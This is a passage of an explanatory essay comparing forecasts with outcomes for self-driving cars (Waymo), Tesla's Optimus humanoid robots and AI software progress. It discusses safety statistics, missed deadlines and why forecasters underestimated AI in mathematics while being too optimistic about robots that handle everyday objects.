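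Google's project, now called Waymo, did succeed. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) dates its public driverless service in Phoenix to 2020, 11 years after the project began. Growth was slow at first, but Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) reports that paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026. Waymo had reached that figure by the end of March, so rides had doubled about every seven months.

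*Robotaxis in den USA* (2026) points out that Waymo has added five metropolitan areas since March but still gives the same figure for weekly rides, so the million rides a week that trade reports expected by the end of the year now look out of reach. The service has about 4,000 cars. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that its California rides reached a record 1.53 million in September, or about 357,000 a week, but that its cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger.

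Waymo's driverless cars have a very good safety record. The company reports that over 271 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, they had about three crashes causing serious injury, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 that people would have had over the same distance. These are Waymo's own calculations, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has independently studied the first 50 million miles. It found 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries, close to Waymo's figure of 82 per cent. Crashes serious enough to report to the police were 68 per cent less common overall, but 4 per cent more common in Austin, where the cars had driven few miles.

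Waymo's comparison covers ordinary streets and leaves out freeways, where the cars have had more trouble. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo started driving passengers on California freeways in November 2025 and paused in May 2026, partly because cars had tried to drive through construction sites. It recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July. On 5 November three cars drove into another construction zone, and the next day a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. California banned Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and the company then suspended freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Nobody was hurt in the construction-zone incidents.

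Waymo's cars still need human help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, they encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars were programmed with the rule for such junctions, but sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and waiting cars blocked the streets. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 to do small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger has left open.

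Urmson's promise has come partly true, about seven years late. In December 2026 Waymo opened accounts for 13- to 17-year-olds in six more cities, so teenagers with a parent's permission can now ride alone in eight areas.

### Will household robots take as long?

If humanoids followed Waymo's timetable, starting with Tesla's first Optimus prototype in 2022, the first public service would begin in 2033, and robots would be working in about 15 cities by 2039. The history of self-driving cars is good evidence that an impressive demonstration can come more than a decade before a useful service. It also suggests that "autonomous" products may depend on remote staff for years, and that growth can be rapid once the product works.

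But the wait for household robots could be considerably shorter than the wait for self-driving cars. Dropping a towel doesn't kill anyone, so companies can sell household robots at a level of reliability that would be unacceptable on a road. 1X is already taking orders for one that will sometimes need a remote expert. Developers also have much better general AI than Waymo had in its early years.

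Other differences could make the wait for household robots longer than the wait for self-driving cars. A car does one job and avoids touching things, while a household robot has to handle thousands of different objects. Car makers already knew how to build vehicles that last for years, and engineers could collect data by having people drive them. Humanoid developers had no robots already at work to provide such data. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla plans to collect it by building 10,000 to 20,000 robots and having them practise in an "Optimus Academy".

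Self-driving cars are therefore a better guide to the kinds of delay that robots will meet than to the number of years.

### Musk's dates for Optimus

In July 2024 Elon Musk wrote that Tesla would have useful humanoids in limited production for its own factories in 2025 and, he hoped, in high production for other companies in 2026. Early in 2025 he expected Tesla to build several thousand that year. Tesla did not announce what it called its first production-quality robots until October 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026).

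In July 2024, Musk forecast that outside customers would get robots in 2026. As of October 2026, he expects to deliver them around the end of 2027. If he originally meant mid-2026, the expected wait fell from two years to about 14 months, a drop of only ten months over a period of 27 months. Lambert reports that the robots' AI, hands and durability still need work, and that one aim is a robot that doesn't wear out after a month.

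Musk's production targets have not become more modest. In late 2025, he wanted to make a million humanoids a year within five years, according to 聯合新聞網's *特斯拉Optimus人形機器人 拚明年底出貨*. He now aims to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, which is the same rate about three years sooner, though he says it could take longer. EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* shows that he was still giving roughly that date in December. Tesla has installed most of a production line designed for a million robots a year, so the plan is serious, but Musk's record is a good reason to add at least a year or two to any date he gives for Optimus.

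### Too cautious about software

Forecasters have recently tended to make the opposite mistake about software, underestimating progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts were also too cautious. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well.

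Todd expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. This was more than most people predicted, but AI reached 94 per cent by September. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, which many readers considered wildly aggressive, put the largest AI company's earnings at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, however, Todd reports that events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of that scenario's speed.

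He gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed it would settle between the old pace and the new one, but it stayed at the new one. He also misread test scores by treating a rise from 2 to 4 per cent as equal to a rise from 10 to 12, when it represents as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20.

Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looks at a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, against an actual result of 40.7. The same forecasters were close on most of the other tests, but 20 points too low on one cybersecurity test.

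Todd's comparisons are about test scores, revenue and the use of AI at work, and none is about robots. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. The commentator Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, similarly thinks that people who said AI would get much better very quickly have clearly been right, but that this doesn't mean they should be believed when they say it will transform the world.

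### Laundry and theorems

A 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues asked the same AI researchers about mental and physical tasks, so their forecasts for the two can be compared directly. Asterisk's 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly* says 352 researchers replied and the survey covered 32 milestones. The essay judged their forecasts to be about right overall, although by then AI could write school essays and robots still couldn't fold laundry properly.

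| Task | Median forecast in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | About 2022 | Reliable folding by 2026, but usually slower than a person |
| Write a good high-school essay | About 2026 | 2022 |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km on two legs | About 2028 | A robot beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026 |
| Prove theorems worth publishing in top mathematics journals | About 2060 | By 2026 |

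The error on theorems is much larger than the others. The researchers expected machines to handle laundry almost four decades before theorems, but theorems came first. Eight years later, researchers had hardly changed their minds about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the Millennium Prize problems, was proved less than two years later. Todd had put the chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

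Robots have done some physical tasks sooner than forecast. The running robot arrived earlier than the researchers predicted, Waymo beat Brooks's date by about eight years, and robots completed most of Benjie Holson's first list well before he expected. But running and driving involve very little handling of objects, and Physical Intelligence trained its robots separately for each of Holson's tasks. Forecasters have most consistently been too optimistic about robots that handle everyday objects in ordinary settings without special preparation.

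### Which forecasts people remember

Memorable forecasts are a poor sample. People repeat Urmson's story about his son because it is funny and turned out to be wrong, and Kurzweil's chess prediction because it was right, but hardly anyone quotes a dull forecast that was off by two years. Brooks also chose which executives to put on his chart, and Todd chose which forecasts to score. The best evidence comes from lists fixed in advance and then graded in full, such as Brooks's predictions from 2018, the survey by Grace and colleagues, and Armstrong's 105 statements from Kurzweil.

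On this evidence, people who extend recent trends in AI software have earned more trust than people who expect the trends to fade. For robots and cars, Brooks's forecasts, which are based on how long it takes to make a machine reliable and put it into use, have been much better than company leaders' promises. But a good record in one subject doesn't carry over to the other. Brooks's judgement about robot hands is no reason to believe his warning of an AI winter, and a forecaster who foresaw the progress in mathematics may know nothing about robot hardware.

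Forecasters on both sides also tend to be too sure of themselves. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, the security researcher Carlini asked readers for ranges that they were 90 per cent confident would contain the answer. One question was what share of contestants the best AI would beat in a well-known programming contest. People gave such narrow ranges that at least half of them would be wrong whatever the answer turned out to be, even though anyone could have given a range from 0 to 100 per cent and been certain of being right.
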